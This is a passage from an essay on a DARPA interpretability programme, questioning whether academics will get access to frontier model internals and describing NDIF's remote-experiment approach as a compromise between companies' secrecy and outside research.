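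Access to the models will probably matter more than the research agenda. DARPA promises universities the use of the companies' models, but applicants are asked on the website for applicants to estimate the "model credits" they need, which sounds like the ordinary paid service that returns only text. One of the five interpretability problems explicitly assumes no access to a model's internals. That problem is reasonable to study, since a military buyer may never get such access either. It would still be odd if a national interpretability programme gave academics no access to the internals of the most powerful models.

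Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had warned the US government about this four months before the Action Plan, in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They wrote that American AI companies were blocking the access that interpretability requires and that foreign competitors were ahead in this respect. Bau leads NDIF and had an interest in promoting its approach, but the approach does offer a compromise. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* explains that researchers can send an experiment to a model on someone else's computers without receiving a copy of the model. A company could install similar software, keep its model secret, and let outsiders repeat the Golden Gate experiment or look for a feature that its own staff had overlooked. The experiments might still reveal trade secrets, but a regulator could review the results first, much as the Dun & Bradstreet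 ruling provides for explanations of credit scores.
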